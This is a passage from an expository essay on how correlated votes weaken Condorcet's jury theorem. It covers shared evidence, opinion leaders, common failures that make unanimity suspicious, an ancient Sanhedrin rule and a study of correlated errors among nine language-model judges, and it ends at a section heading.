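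The result depends on the mean being exactly one half. If it is any higher, the jury theorem's conclusion holds almost surely, and if it is any lower, large majorities are almost surely wrong, so Romaniega Sancho calls the theorem a "double-edged sword". The result also depends on drawing each voter's competence separately. If all voters share one competence, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one half instead of zero.

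The result of a mass vote can usually rule out the model with separate competences and a mean of one half. Under that model, the margin would be about √n, or 10,000 votes in 100 million, and a 51 to 49 result has a margin two hundred times as large. A margin that wide means that something has moved many voters in the same direction. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) gives an opinion leader, advertising and a promotional campaign as examples of influences that many voters respond to at once. To estimate w, an observer needs to find out whether the same message would have persuaded as many people if it had been false.

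## Votes that share a cause

Among 100,000 independent voters, each with a competence of only 0.51, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion votes, by a calculation of Dietrich and Spiekermann. A very small correlation destroys this result. Suppose that any two voters are both right 26.3 per cent of the time, instead of the 26.0 per cent that independence implies. In general, with ρ for the correlation,

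probability that two voters are both right = p² + ρp(1 − p)

so this is a correlation of 0.01. If it comes from a shared tendency to err that varies smoothly from one question to the next, the majority is right with a probability of only about 0.58, and a hundred million voters would do no better.

In a large vote, the voters' independent errors largely cancel, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from errors they share. What we can infer from the tally therefore depends on what the voters have in common.

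### Shared evidence

Jurors all hear the same evidence about a crime they did not see, and most legal systems forbid them to use any other evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) therefore model the truth as influencing the votes only through this shared evidence.

The votes are then independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty" will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. Under Condorcet's assumption, she would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

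In this model, competence instead means the probability that a juror interprets the evidence as an ideal observer would, and even an ideal observer can be wrong. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the best interpretation of the evidence may be that the person was there. Adding jurors reduces mistakes of interpretation but can't correct for misleading evidence. Suppose each juror interprets the evidence correctly with probability 0.7, and the evidence points to the truth in nine cases out of ten. One juror is right with probability 0.66, and a majority of thirteen with probability 0.85. No jury, however large, can exceed 0.90, so going from one juror to thirteen achieves most of the possible improvement.

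To find the posterior, let e₁ be the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and e₀ the probability that it points to innocence if he is innocent. With L for Condorcet's likelihood ratio, (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, a majority for guilt gives

likelihood ratio = [e₁L + (1 − e₁)] ÷ [(1 − e₀)L + e₀]

If e₁ and e₀ both equal 1 − w, this is the formula for an electorate that has a chance w of being misled, so w is the probability that the evidence as a whole points the wrong way. The model also allows a different ceiling for each verdict. As the margin grows, the likelihood ratio approaches e₁/(1 − e₀) for guilt and e₀/(1 − e₁) for innocence. If e₁ is 0.95 and e₀ is 0.8, a majority for guilt can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 4.75, and a majority for acquittal can multiply the odds of innocence by at most 16. With an even prior, the posterior can't exceed 0.83 for guilt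 or 0.94 for innocence. Dietrich and List point out that if conviction requires a probability above 0.95, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not justify it.

It can also be proved that when the members of a very large jury share the same evidence, the majority is no more likely to be right if the vote is unanimous than if it is close to the share expected from the jurors' competence, because either vote shows only which way the evidence points. This result assumes that all bodies of evidence are equally easy to interpret. If misleading evidence also tends to be ambiguous, it will divide the jurors more, and a wide margin will again be stronger evidence than a narrow one that the majority is right.

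Voters in a referendum don't sit through the same trial, as jurors do, but they can share causes of error even without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists can't consult each other, but they have all read the same misleadingly healthy bank accounts and interpret them with the same theories about how credit risks are related. Even weather that gives them all headaches could make their errors coincide. These common causes make the votes dependent, whether or not they are evidence about the question.

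### An opinion leader

In the model of Boland, Proschan and Tong, published in 1989, the common cause is a person whom the voters sometimes copy. The leader does not vote. Each voter adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise relies on his or her own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into correlations. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, then

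ρ = π²

because two voters share an error only through the leader, and both copy the leader with probability π². An electorate in which everyone copies the leader 30 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.09. (If the leader's competence is different, the formula also depends on both competences.)

A leader who is right only adds to the majority for the right answer. When the leader is wrong, a fraction (1 − π)p of a large electorate still votes correctly. If this fraction is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be right whatever the leader thinks. If it is below one half, the majority is right only when the leader is.

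| Voters' own competence | Copying rate at which the leader decides the result | Correlation at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 0.082 |

(The last column assumes that the leader is as competent as the voters.) When voters are barely competent, a source that only one in fifty of them copies can therefore decide the result.

Copying can make a majority more reliable. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, notes that the philosopher David Estlund found conditions under which opinion leaders have this effect. In a committee of eleven with a competence of 0.51, for example, the majority is right with probability 0.53. If each member half the time copies a leader with a competence of 0.9, that rises to 0.88. In a large electorate, a majority of independent voters would almost certainly be right, and copying the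 same leader would lower that probability to 0.9.

Someone who knew how often voters copy a leader could learn a lot from the tally. Suppose that voters in a large electorate copy the leader 30 per cent of the time and otherwise judge independently, and that the leader and the independent judgements are each right with probability 0.6. When the leader is right, 72 per cent of the electorate votes correctly. When the leader is wrong, only 42 per cent does, so the wrong answer wins with 58 per cent. A 72 per cent majority is therefore almost certainly right, while a 58 per cent majority is almost certainly wrong. In practice nobody knows the rates precisely enough to conclude this, but the example shows that when votes are correlated, a moderate majority can be evidence that the majority is wrong.

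### The effective number of votes

A simple way to describe the loss of information is to ask how many independent votes would be as informative as the correlated votes cast. The share of voters who are right varies by chance from one question to another. For n independent voters, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which gives

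effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble their neighbours. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 12 voters | 100 voters | 100 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.0 | 99 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
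| 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Independence matters much more in a mass vote than on a committee. A correlation of 0.01 between votes hardly affects a jury of twelve, but it reduces a hundred million votes to the equivalent of a hundred independent ones.

The limit is easiest to interpret when voters divide among a few sources. Suppose five newspapers judge a question independently, each is right with probability 0.7, and each is read by a fifth of the electorate, who vote as their paper does. Two randomly chosen voters have a one in five chance of reading the same paper, so the average correlation is 0.2 and the effective number is five. A result of 60 per cent to 40 is equivalent to a 3 to 2 vote among newspapers, and the majority is right with probability 0.70. At 80 to 20 the probability is 0.93. These probabilities depend on the vote share and are the same for a thousand readers as for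 a hundred million, because the absolute margin mostly reflects the papers' circulation.

Local influence reduces the effective number of independent votes much less than influence that reaches everyone. If each of 100 million voters were perfectly correlated with 100 relatives and friends and with nobody else, the effective number would still be about 990,000. A single broadcast that produced a correlation of 0.01 between all pairs of voters would reduce it to about 100, which is ten thousand times smaller.

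The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't always give the probability that the majority is right, because two patterns of dependence with the same correlation can produce very different probabilities. With a competence of 0.6 and a copying rate of 30 per cent, an electorate with an opinion leader has about 11 effective votes. A majority of eleven independent voters would be right with probability 0.75, but the majority of this electorate is right only as often as its leader, with probability 0.6. With a copying rate of 10 per cent, the effective number is 100. A majority of a hundred independent voters would be right with probability 0.98, while the majority of this electorate is almost certain to be right.

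### A common shock

When voters follow one opinion leader, who is either right or wrong, the share of voters who answer correctly takes one of two values. More often, many influences combine, and the share can take any value from 0 to 1. Let q be that share on a given question. It is high when the available information is good and low when it is misleading. Once q is fixed, the votes are independent.

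The simplest flexible assumption is that q follows a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to qᵃ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵇ⁻¹. The formula for a large electorate then comes from a short derivation rather than from a published theorem. A beta distribution has mean a/(a + b), which is the average competence p. The correlation between two votes is the variance of q divided by p(1 − p), which works out as 1/(a + b + 1). Solving for a and b gives

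a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For a very large electorate and a majority share of s, Poisson's formula gives the likelihood ratio as the density of q at s divided by its density at 1 − s:

likelihood ratio = sᵃ⁻¹(1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹ ÷ (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹sᵇ⁻¹ = (s/(1 − s))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Substituting for a and b gives the result,

posterior odds = prior odds × (s/(1 − s))ᴷ, where K = (2p − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The formula now depends on the vote share, raised to a power that increases with competence and decreases with correlation. It no longer includes the number of voters or the absolute margin. Condorcet's formula instead has competence as the base and the margin as the exponent.

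With a competence of 0.6, a correlation of 0.1 and an even prior, K is 1.8. A 60 per cent majority then multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power 1.8, or 2.07, so it is right with probability 0.67. A 51 per cent majority is right with probability 0.52, and a 90 per cent majority with probability 0.98. If the correlation is only 0.01, K rises to 19.8 and the probability for a 51 per cent majority rises to 0.69. When K is 1, the posterior equals the vote share, as when competence is two thirds and the correlation is one quarter, which is equivalent to the prior φ(p) = 2p.

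For smaller groups, chance variation matters too. The exact likelihood ratio for h votes against k is then a product of m terms:

likelihood ratio = (a + k)/(b + k) × (a + k + 1)/(b + k + 1) × … × (a + h − 1)/(b + h − 1)

The terms get closer to 1 as k increases, so each vote in the margin counts for less when there are many opposed votes. For an 8 to 6 vote among advisers with a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 1.94, and the majority is right with probability 0.66, compared with 0.845 if the advisers are independent. With a competence of 0.6 and the same correlation, List's unanimous jury of twelve is right with probability 0.92, compared with 0.992 if the jurors are independent. The majority in the 507 to 493 vote is right with probability 0.51, compared with 0.997 if the voters are independent.

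The beta distribution is convenient, and a model of imitation also gives a reason to expect it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* models voters who begin with no information of their own and repeatedly copy people they meet at random, either other voters or a few committed leaders who never change their minds. If voters only imitate and never react against what they hear, the long-run vote count has the same distribution as if *q* were drawn from a beta distribution, where *a* is the number of leaders for the right answer and *b* is the number for the wrong one.

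With three leaders for the right answer and two for the wrong one, each voter is right with probability 0.6, the correlation between votes is one sixth, and K is 1. A majority of 60 per cent is then right with probability 0.60, and in a large electorate the majority is right about 69 per cent of the time. Talking to one another adds no information but makes the voters' errors coincide. If they listened only to the leaders, their votes would be independent and the majority would almost certainly be right.

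In the paper's simulations, networks with a few very well-connected voters produced higher correlations between votes and less accurate majorities than random networks did. Networks in which people mostly meet their neighbours had the opposite effect.

The formula for K assumes that voters recognise both answers equally well and that the observer knows p and ρ. It also depends on the smooth shape of the beta distribution, because with a dominant opinion leader the same competence and correlation can make a 58 per cent majority almost certainly wrong. The formula would need another term to include a separate chance of common failure, an event that makes all voters give the same answer regardless of the truth.

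### How much correlation a jury theorem tolerates

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as a group grows, if the average correlation between votes is low enough. Pivato proves a theorem that includes Ladha's as a special case and also covers votes among several options and averages of numerical estimates. Its main condition is that the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If every voter has the same probability p of being right, the covariance between two votes is their correlation times p(1 − p).

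A standard inequality explains the condition. If the share of right votes has mean p and variance V, the probability that it is one half or less is at most

V ÷ (V + (p − ½)²)

If the average correlation ρ vanishes as the group grows, so does V, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If ρ stays fixed, V can't fall below ρp(1 − p). To guarantee a 0.95 probability that the majority is right, however the votes depend on each other, the correlation in a large electorate must be about 0.002 or less at a competence of 0.6, and about 0.00002 or less at 0.51. Some patterns of dependence allow more correlation. At a competence of 0.6, for example, an opinion leader does no harm until the correlation reaches 0.028.

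Pivato identifies two realistic situations in which the condition holds. In one, voters influence each other through a social network that isn't too densely connected. In the other, they deliberate by repeatedly moving their opinions towards the average of those around them, and no individual has too much influence on the outcome. Both exclude a source, such as a national broadcaster or a campaign, that reaches a fixed fraction of the population however large the population becomes.

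When a shared cause reaches every voter, a weaker theorem still holds. Ladha proved in 1993 that a majority is at least as reliable as one voter for several families of distributions of q, the probability that a voter is right on a given question. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise this result by assuming that voters meet easy questions at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are then never less reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches only the probability that q exceeds one half, plus half the probability that it equals one half. With a beta distribution, a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is about 0.74, close to the 0.73 for ten independent voters. On this view, discussion before a vote can be worthwhile even though it gives voters more errors in common, because it may lead most of them to the right answer on questions that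 most would otherwise get wrong.

Even the weaker theorem needs some assumption about the pattern of dependence. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a model in which pairs of jurors are correlated but there is no further dependence among three or more. In this model a jury can do worse than one of its members. Three jurors with a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 reach the right majority with probability 0.576. If a beta distribution produces the same competence and correlation, the probability is 0.608. Individual competence and pairwise correlation are therefore not enough to determine whether a jury does better than a single juror. Kaniovski and Zaigraev stress that the pairwise model suits only committees, because it forces the correlation towards zero as the group grows.

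Votes can also be negatively correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* reports Ladha's 1992 result that voters from groups that tend to make opposite mistakes can form a reliable majority even if some of them are poorly informed. In a mass vote, an even balance between partisan sources may therefore matter more than the quality of any one source.

### Nine language models

Correlation is easiest to measure when the same voters answer many questions with known answers, which language models can do cheaply. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the right answer.

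The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel chose the right answer for 72.0 per cent of the pairs, hardly more than the best single model (71.8 per cent). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

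All nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. These counts also allow a test of the common-shock model. Independent judges with the models' average competence of 0.675 would all be right on about 29 pairs and would almost never all be wrong. A beta distribution with the same competence and a correlation of 0.39 predicts that all nine would be right on 288 pairs and wrong on 47. The calculation was not fitted to either count, so the agreement is good evidence that the beta distribution describes this panel well.

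Varying the instructions and settings hardly changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. Each of the three most highly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the votes also did little to help. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority on these questions, and across four sets of questions the stable weighting methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

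Part of the measured correlation may come from the answer key. If the models agree with each other but not with most of the human labellers, the study counts a shared error, even if the sentence pair is ambiguous or the labellers are wrong. The answer key can't explain all of the correlation, because it was 0.44 on a separate test where the models compared two replies and the right choice did not depend on a poll of people.

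### Correlation among people

Kohli also estimates that, on the same kind of question, ten human labels drawn at random from the hundred for each item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. If the human correlations held for a whole electorate, its votes would be worth between 6 and 12 independent votes.

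These figures are probably too low, because the right answer is defined as the label the people themselves chose most often. The data therefore don't record a shared error when most people are wrong, and those are the questions that matter most for judging a majority. The human and model figures are also not strictly comparable, because only the models were scored against an answer key that others had written.

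Courts provide another estimate. The gap between Poisson's figures for jurors' competence on crimes against the person and crimes against property (0.679 and 0.777) by itself implies a correlation of about 0.01 between jurors who decide a randomly chosen case, and variation within each category must add to it. The American first ballots that Solomon describes, with their excess of unanimous and even votes, allow a better estimate. A common-shock model can explain most of that excess with a prior of 0.69, a competence of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.1:

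| Votes for acquittal | Ballots observed | Expected, independent jurors | Expected, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 33 | 44 |
| 1 to 5 | 105 | 122 | 106 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 7 to 11 | 41 | 55 | 50 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 | 20 |

The fit isn't perfect, and some of the pattern could arise because jurors recognise guilt and innocence unequally well. But a correlation of around 0.1 clearly fits the data better than zero, and it considerably lowers the probability that a narrow majority is right. With an even prior and jurors whose competence is 0.85, a seven-to-five majority would be right with probability 0.97 if the jurors were independent, and 0.79 if their correlation is 0.1.

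The models' 0.39 does not carry over to human voters, because developers train language models on much the same text with similar methods, while people differ more in what they have read and experienced. The models in the study were released in 2024 and 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models either. The arithmetic does carry over, since it applies to any voters whose errors have a common source, and so does the finding that voters with different origins can still make the same mistakes.

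The human figures come from sentence puzzles and criminal trials, where nobody was campaigning. A referendum campaign exposes millions of people to the same arguments, so the correlation between votes could well be higher. But people with opposed loyalties may reject each other's arguments, which would lower it. No direct measurement settles this, because that would require many mass votes on questions whose answers later became known.

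An observer can still interpret a given correlation, because ρ is the variance of the share of voters who are right, divided by p(1 − p). At a competence of 0.6, a correlation of 0.1 means that this share typically varies by about 15 percentage points from one question to another. A correlation of 0.01 means about 5 points, and 0.0001 about half a point. To treat 100 million votes as even ten thousand independent ones, the observer must believe that shared influences typically move this share by no more than about half a point. If they move it by five points, up on some questions and down on others, the 100 million votes are equivalent to about a hundred independent ones.

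## Why unanimity can weaken the evidence

Laplace treats a unanimous vote as a sign that each judge was almost certain to decide correctly, except when "some passions or some common prejudgments mislead all the judges". His formula leaves out these exceptions. It gives a 1 in 8192 chance of error after a 12 to 0 vote, and each further vote on the same side halves that chance. If the formula includes a term for the exceptions, each further vote on the same side makes the majority more likely to be right only up to a point, and less likely after that.

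### A failure that makes everyone agree

Suppose there is a probability e of a common failure that makes every voter say yes whatever the truth is, such as a forged document that all of them believe. Otherwise, they judge independently with competence p. If yes is right, a unanimous yes comes either from the failure or from n correct judgments. If no is right, it comes either from the failure or from n mistakes. Therefore

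likelihood ratio = [e + (1 − e)pⁿ] ÷ [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ]

As n grows, pⁿ and (1 − p)ⁿ both shrink towards zero, so the ratio approaches e/e, or 1, and the posterior returns to the prior. The table assumes a competence of 0.9 and an even prior.

| Unanimous yes votes | Probability that yes is right, if e = 0 | Probability that yes is right, if e = 0.01 | Probability that the failure occurred, if e = 0.01 |
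|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.03 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.973 | 0.05 |
| 20 | over 0.9999 | 0.929 | 0.14 |
| 50 | over 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 | over 0.9999 | 0.501 | 0.999 |

Fifty independent voters who are each right with probability 0.9 will all be right only about once in 194 votes. Suppose that once in a hundred votes, a failure makes everyone vote yes whichever answer is right. If yes and no were equally likely to be right beforehand, then after fifty yes votes the probability that the failure happened is about 0.80. If it happened, the votes are no evidence and the probability that yes is right is still 0.5. If it didn't, yes is almost certainly right. The overall probability that yes is right is therefore about 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.60.

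An electorate with a chance w of being misled behaved differently. Its posterior rose to a ceiling of 1 − w and stayed there, because misled voters with a competence of 1 − p disagree with one another as often as sound voters do. A wide margin was then no sign that anything had gone wrong. Here the failure produces more agreement than sound judgment does, so agreement is evidence of failure. (A unanimous no keeps its full strength, because this particular failure produces only yes votes.)

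### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a milder failure, which makes each yes vote very likely but not certain. Its first example is a Roman pot found in British soil and made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. However, some potters in both countries added the element themselves. Their pots, 1 per cent of the total, test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. With an even prior, five positive results out of five make it 0.95 probable that the pot is British. Longer unbroken runs of positive results give a lower probability, 0.90 after ten and 0.62 after twenty.

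The same calculation applies to police identity parades. In an experiment with a simulated crime, witnesses picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was present. From this experiment, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. They suppose that the police run 1 per cent of parades so badly that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. The probability of guilt peaks at 0.94 with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 0.52 with thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is this bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The model assumes that a bad parade is biased for every witness, but the police might run it properly for some of them.

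A very rare failure can matter when people rely on very high confidence. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers, and it checks each candidate with a test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of accepting a non-prime to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that, over a month, there is about a 1 in 4 trillion chance that a memory error will make the program accept every number. After about 21 repetitions, further tests hardly reduce the risk, which remains more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended level.

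These results assume that votes carry no information once the failure has occurred. If they carry a little, the posterior falls and then rises again. Suppose the adulterated pots test positive 91 per cent of the time if they are British and 89 per cent if they are Italian. The probability of British origin then falls to about 0.67 after thirty positive results, but climbs back to 0.90 after a hundred.

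### A court that acquitted on a unanimous vote

In ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges, called a Sanhedrin, tried most capital cases. It needed a majority of at least two to convict, but if all the judges voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues suggest a statistical reason for the rule. They borrow estimates from a study of juries, so that each judge votes to convict 75 per cent of guilty defendants and 14 per cent of innocent ones. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict with probability 0.95 whatever the truth is. If 1 per cent of trials are biased and half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt depends on the vote as follows:

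| Votes to convict, out of 23 | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 21 | 0.95 |
| 22 | 0.79 |
| 23 | 0.59 |

On these figures, the rule prevents about 31 per cent of wrongful convictions but acquits about one guilty defendant in 230. The exact values deserve little weight because the judges discussed the case and so did not vote independently, as Gunn and colleagues acknowledge.

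The Talmud gives a procedural reason. In Sefaria's translation, it comes in the discussion after Rav Kahana states the rule. Judges must wait overnight before convicting, in case one of them thinks of a ground for acquittal, but if they all favour conviction already, nobody will look for one. Abraham, in *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted*, reports that the accepted explanation is nevertheless the fear of bias, since in almost every case at least one of the 23 judges should see something in the defendant's favour. The reader whose question he was answering had objected that unanimity might simply mean the defendant was obviously guilty.

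That objection exposes a gap in the model, which fixes the judges' competence in advance and so leaves no room for an obvious case. Suppose that, with probability t, a question is so clear that everybody answers it correctly. With e again the probability that everybody says yes regardless, a very large unanimous yes vote gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 + t/e)

If one question in five is this clear and one in a hundred suffers a common failure, the odds that yes is right rise by a factor of 21, which takes an even prior to a probability of 0.95. If only one question in a hundred is this clear, the probability is 0.67. Neither probability depends on the number of voters, and an observer has to judge how often clear questions and common failures occur.

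Laplace's prior on competence allows for easy questions but not for perfectly clear ones. Under this prior, a 1 per cent chance of common failure raises the chance of error to about 0.06 after a 12 to 0 vote and to 0.17 after a 50 to 0 vote.

### Too little dissent

Laplace took his figure of 1 in 8192 to describe English juries, which had to be unanimous. Poisson's estimates for French jurors, a competence of about ¾ and a prior probability of guilt of 0.64, imply that such juries could not have been voting independently. Twelve independent jurors would all vote to convict with probability

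0.64 × 0.75¹² + 0.36 × 0.25¹² = 0.020

or about one case in fifty. They would all vote to acquit in about one case in 88, and in the remaining 97 per cent of cases they would disagree. If English juries reached verdicts as a matter of routine, Poisson concludes, this must usually have been by "a kind of arrangement", in which some jurors gave up their own opinion.

The arrangement makes an English conviction much weaker evidence of guilt. If twelve independent jurors with these values had all voted guilty, the chance of error would be about 1 in 945,000. If instead the minority always gives way to the majority, a unanimous conviction shows only that at least seven jurors favoured it at first, and the chance of error is about 1 in 119. Such a verdict is still reliable, but no more so than a French conviction by seven votes or more.

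Sasahara and colleagues use this kind of comparison as a general check on panels of AI advisers. They calculate how often independent advisers would split, with at least two votes on each side, and compare this with how often the real panel splits. If the real panel still splits less often after they account for easy questions, unequal accuracy and sampling error, they call the shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence that the votes depend on one another. In their simulated panels, correlated votes produce fewer splits and more unanimous mistakes than independent votes would. The nine language models that were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions are a real example of such mistakes.

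Easy questions can produce a deficit of splits even when advisers are independent. The 61 per cent rate of splits among twenty independent advisers assumes a competence of 0.9 on every question. If their competence were 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.81 on the other half, the average would still be 0.9, but they would split on only 47 per cent. An observer who knew only the average would find a deficit, although the majority would almost always be right. Sasahara and colleagues also warn that the size of a deficit does not directly measure the strength of the dependence. A deficit can be measured only over many votes, so for a question voted on once, the observer still needs some estimate of e.

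### When agreement makes witnesses more credible

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reach the opposite conclusion from a model in which agreement improves the standing of whoever supplies it. In Bovens and Hartmann (2002), *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. They prove that a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support. If the reports are directly about the hypothesis, n positive reports give

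likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)aⁿ] ÷ [(1 − r)aⁿ]

With r and a both 0.5 and an even prior, the probability that the hypothesis is true is 0.75 after one positive report, 0.83 after two and 0.999 after ten. A randomiser would seldom give ten positive reports in a row, so the probability that the instrument is reliable also rises to 0.998.

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that agreement between reports from a single instrument can even be stronger evidence than agreement between independent instruments. Suppose that r is 0.1 and a randomiser gives a positive report one time in five. Two positive reports from one instrument then give the hypothesis a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for one positive report from each of two independent instruments. The repeated positive report is evidence that the instrument isn't a randomiser, and this outweighs the loss of independence.

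The disagreement with Gunn and colleagues rests on two assumptions: what an unreliable source does, and whether a reliable source ever errs. If an unreliable source always says yes, a is 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r) however many reports arrive. With r at one half, the probability stays at 0.67. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never errs, so a long run of positive reports is more likely to come from a reliable instrument than from a randomiser, even when a is 0.9. In the example of the pot, a working test errs 30 per cent of the time, so a long run of positive results is more likely to come from an adulterated pot. In both models, unanimity favours whichever state produces yes answers most consistently. The hypothesis becomes more probable only if the answers in that state also depend on the truth.

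Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers in their model. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) points out that the model also cannot represent a source that systematically lies, which is as consistent as a perfect one. If an instrument has a 0.5 probability of being always right and a 0.05 probability of being always wrong, and otherwise randomises, no number of positive reports from it can multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by more than ten.

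In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann say that when witnesses' separate reports all point to the butler, their agreement counts for little if the witnesses had a chance to confer. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, adds that agreement alone does not make a claim more probable unless the witnesses have some credibility individually. Bovens and Hartmann's model suits an instrument with erratic faults. Gunn and colleagues' assumptions fit a mass vote better, because voters misled by the same campaign tend to give the same wrong answer, and even well-informed voters make mistakes.

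### One dissenting vote, and a vote of 90 to 10

If a common failure makes everybody say yes, a single no vote proves that it did not happen. With a competence of 0.9 and a failure probability e of 0.01, yes is right with probability 0.60 after a vote of 50 to 0, but a vote of 49 to 1 multiplies the odds that yes is right by more than 10⁴⁵. One ballot should not make so much difference, because a real failure would leave a few people unaffected and some voters would mark the wrong box. If the failure instead makes each voter say yes with probability 0.95, the results are much closer, at 0.88 for 50 to 0 and 0.94 for 49 to 1.

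The simple formula therefore ignores the possibility of a failure, which a 90 to 10 vote does not rule out. Suppose a hundred voters each have a competence of 0.7, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that makes each of them say yes with probability 0.9, whichever answer is right. A 70 to 30 vote for yes makes yes almost certainly right, but a 90 to 10 vote leaves the probability at 0.50, because the voters would hardly ever produce that margin if they were voting independently.

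That example assumes exact knowledge of how people vote, which is unrealistic for a large electorate. Suppose instead that, without a failure, the yes share averages 70 per cent when yes is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, and that a failure brings the average to 90 per cent either way. In each case the share varies around its average with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With an even prior, the probability that yes is right is:

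| Yes share | Failure has probability 0.01 | Failure has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Here, a 90 per cent majority is less likely to be right than a 70 per cent one only because sound judgment seldom produces so large a share. If sound judgment usually produced 90 per cent majorities on comparable questions, such a majority would be right with probability 0.99 at the lower failure rate and 0.91 at the higher.

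## The certainty an irreversible choice requires, and the margin that supplies it

A 0.91 probability that the majority is right is ample for some decisions and far too low for others. Suppose that a yes vote leads to some action. Let the gain be how much better acting is than not acting if yes is right, and the loss how much worse acting is if yes is wrong. If yes is right with probability P, acting does more good than harm on average when P × gain exceeds (1 − P) × loss, which means when

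P > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, c. In terms of odds, the posterior odds must exceed the ratio of loss to gain. The threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain.

Because loss and gain both compare acting with not acting, the threshold depends on the values of four outcomes. Angere, Olsson and Genot (2016), in *Inquiry and Deliberation in Judicial Systems*, assign values to criminal verdicts. They give −10 to convicting an innocent person and −1 to acquitting a guilty one, following Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They give 1 to convicting a guilty person and 8 to acquitting an innocent one. The loss from a wrongful conviction is 18 (from 8 down to −10), the gain from a rightful one is 2 (from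 −1 up to 1), and the threshold is 18/(18 + 2), or 0.9.

They chose the value of 8 to produce that result, because American judges in a survey equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with about 90 per cent certainty. Another study they cite calculated a threshold of only about 52 per cent from how jurors said they valued the outcomes, so the standard of proof people state can evidently be stricter than the one their values imply.

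### Condorcet's and Laplace's tolerable errors

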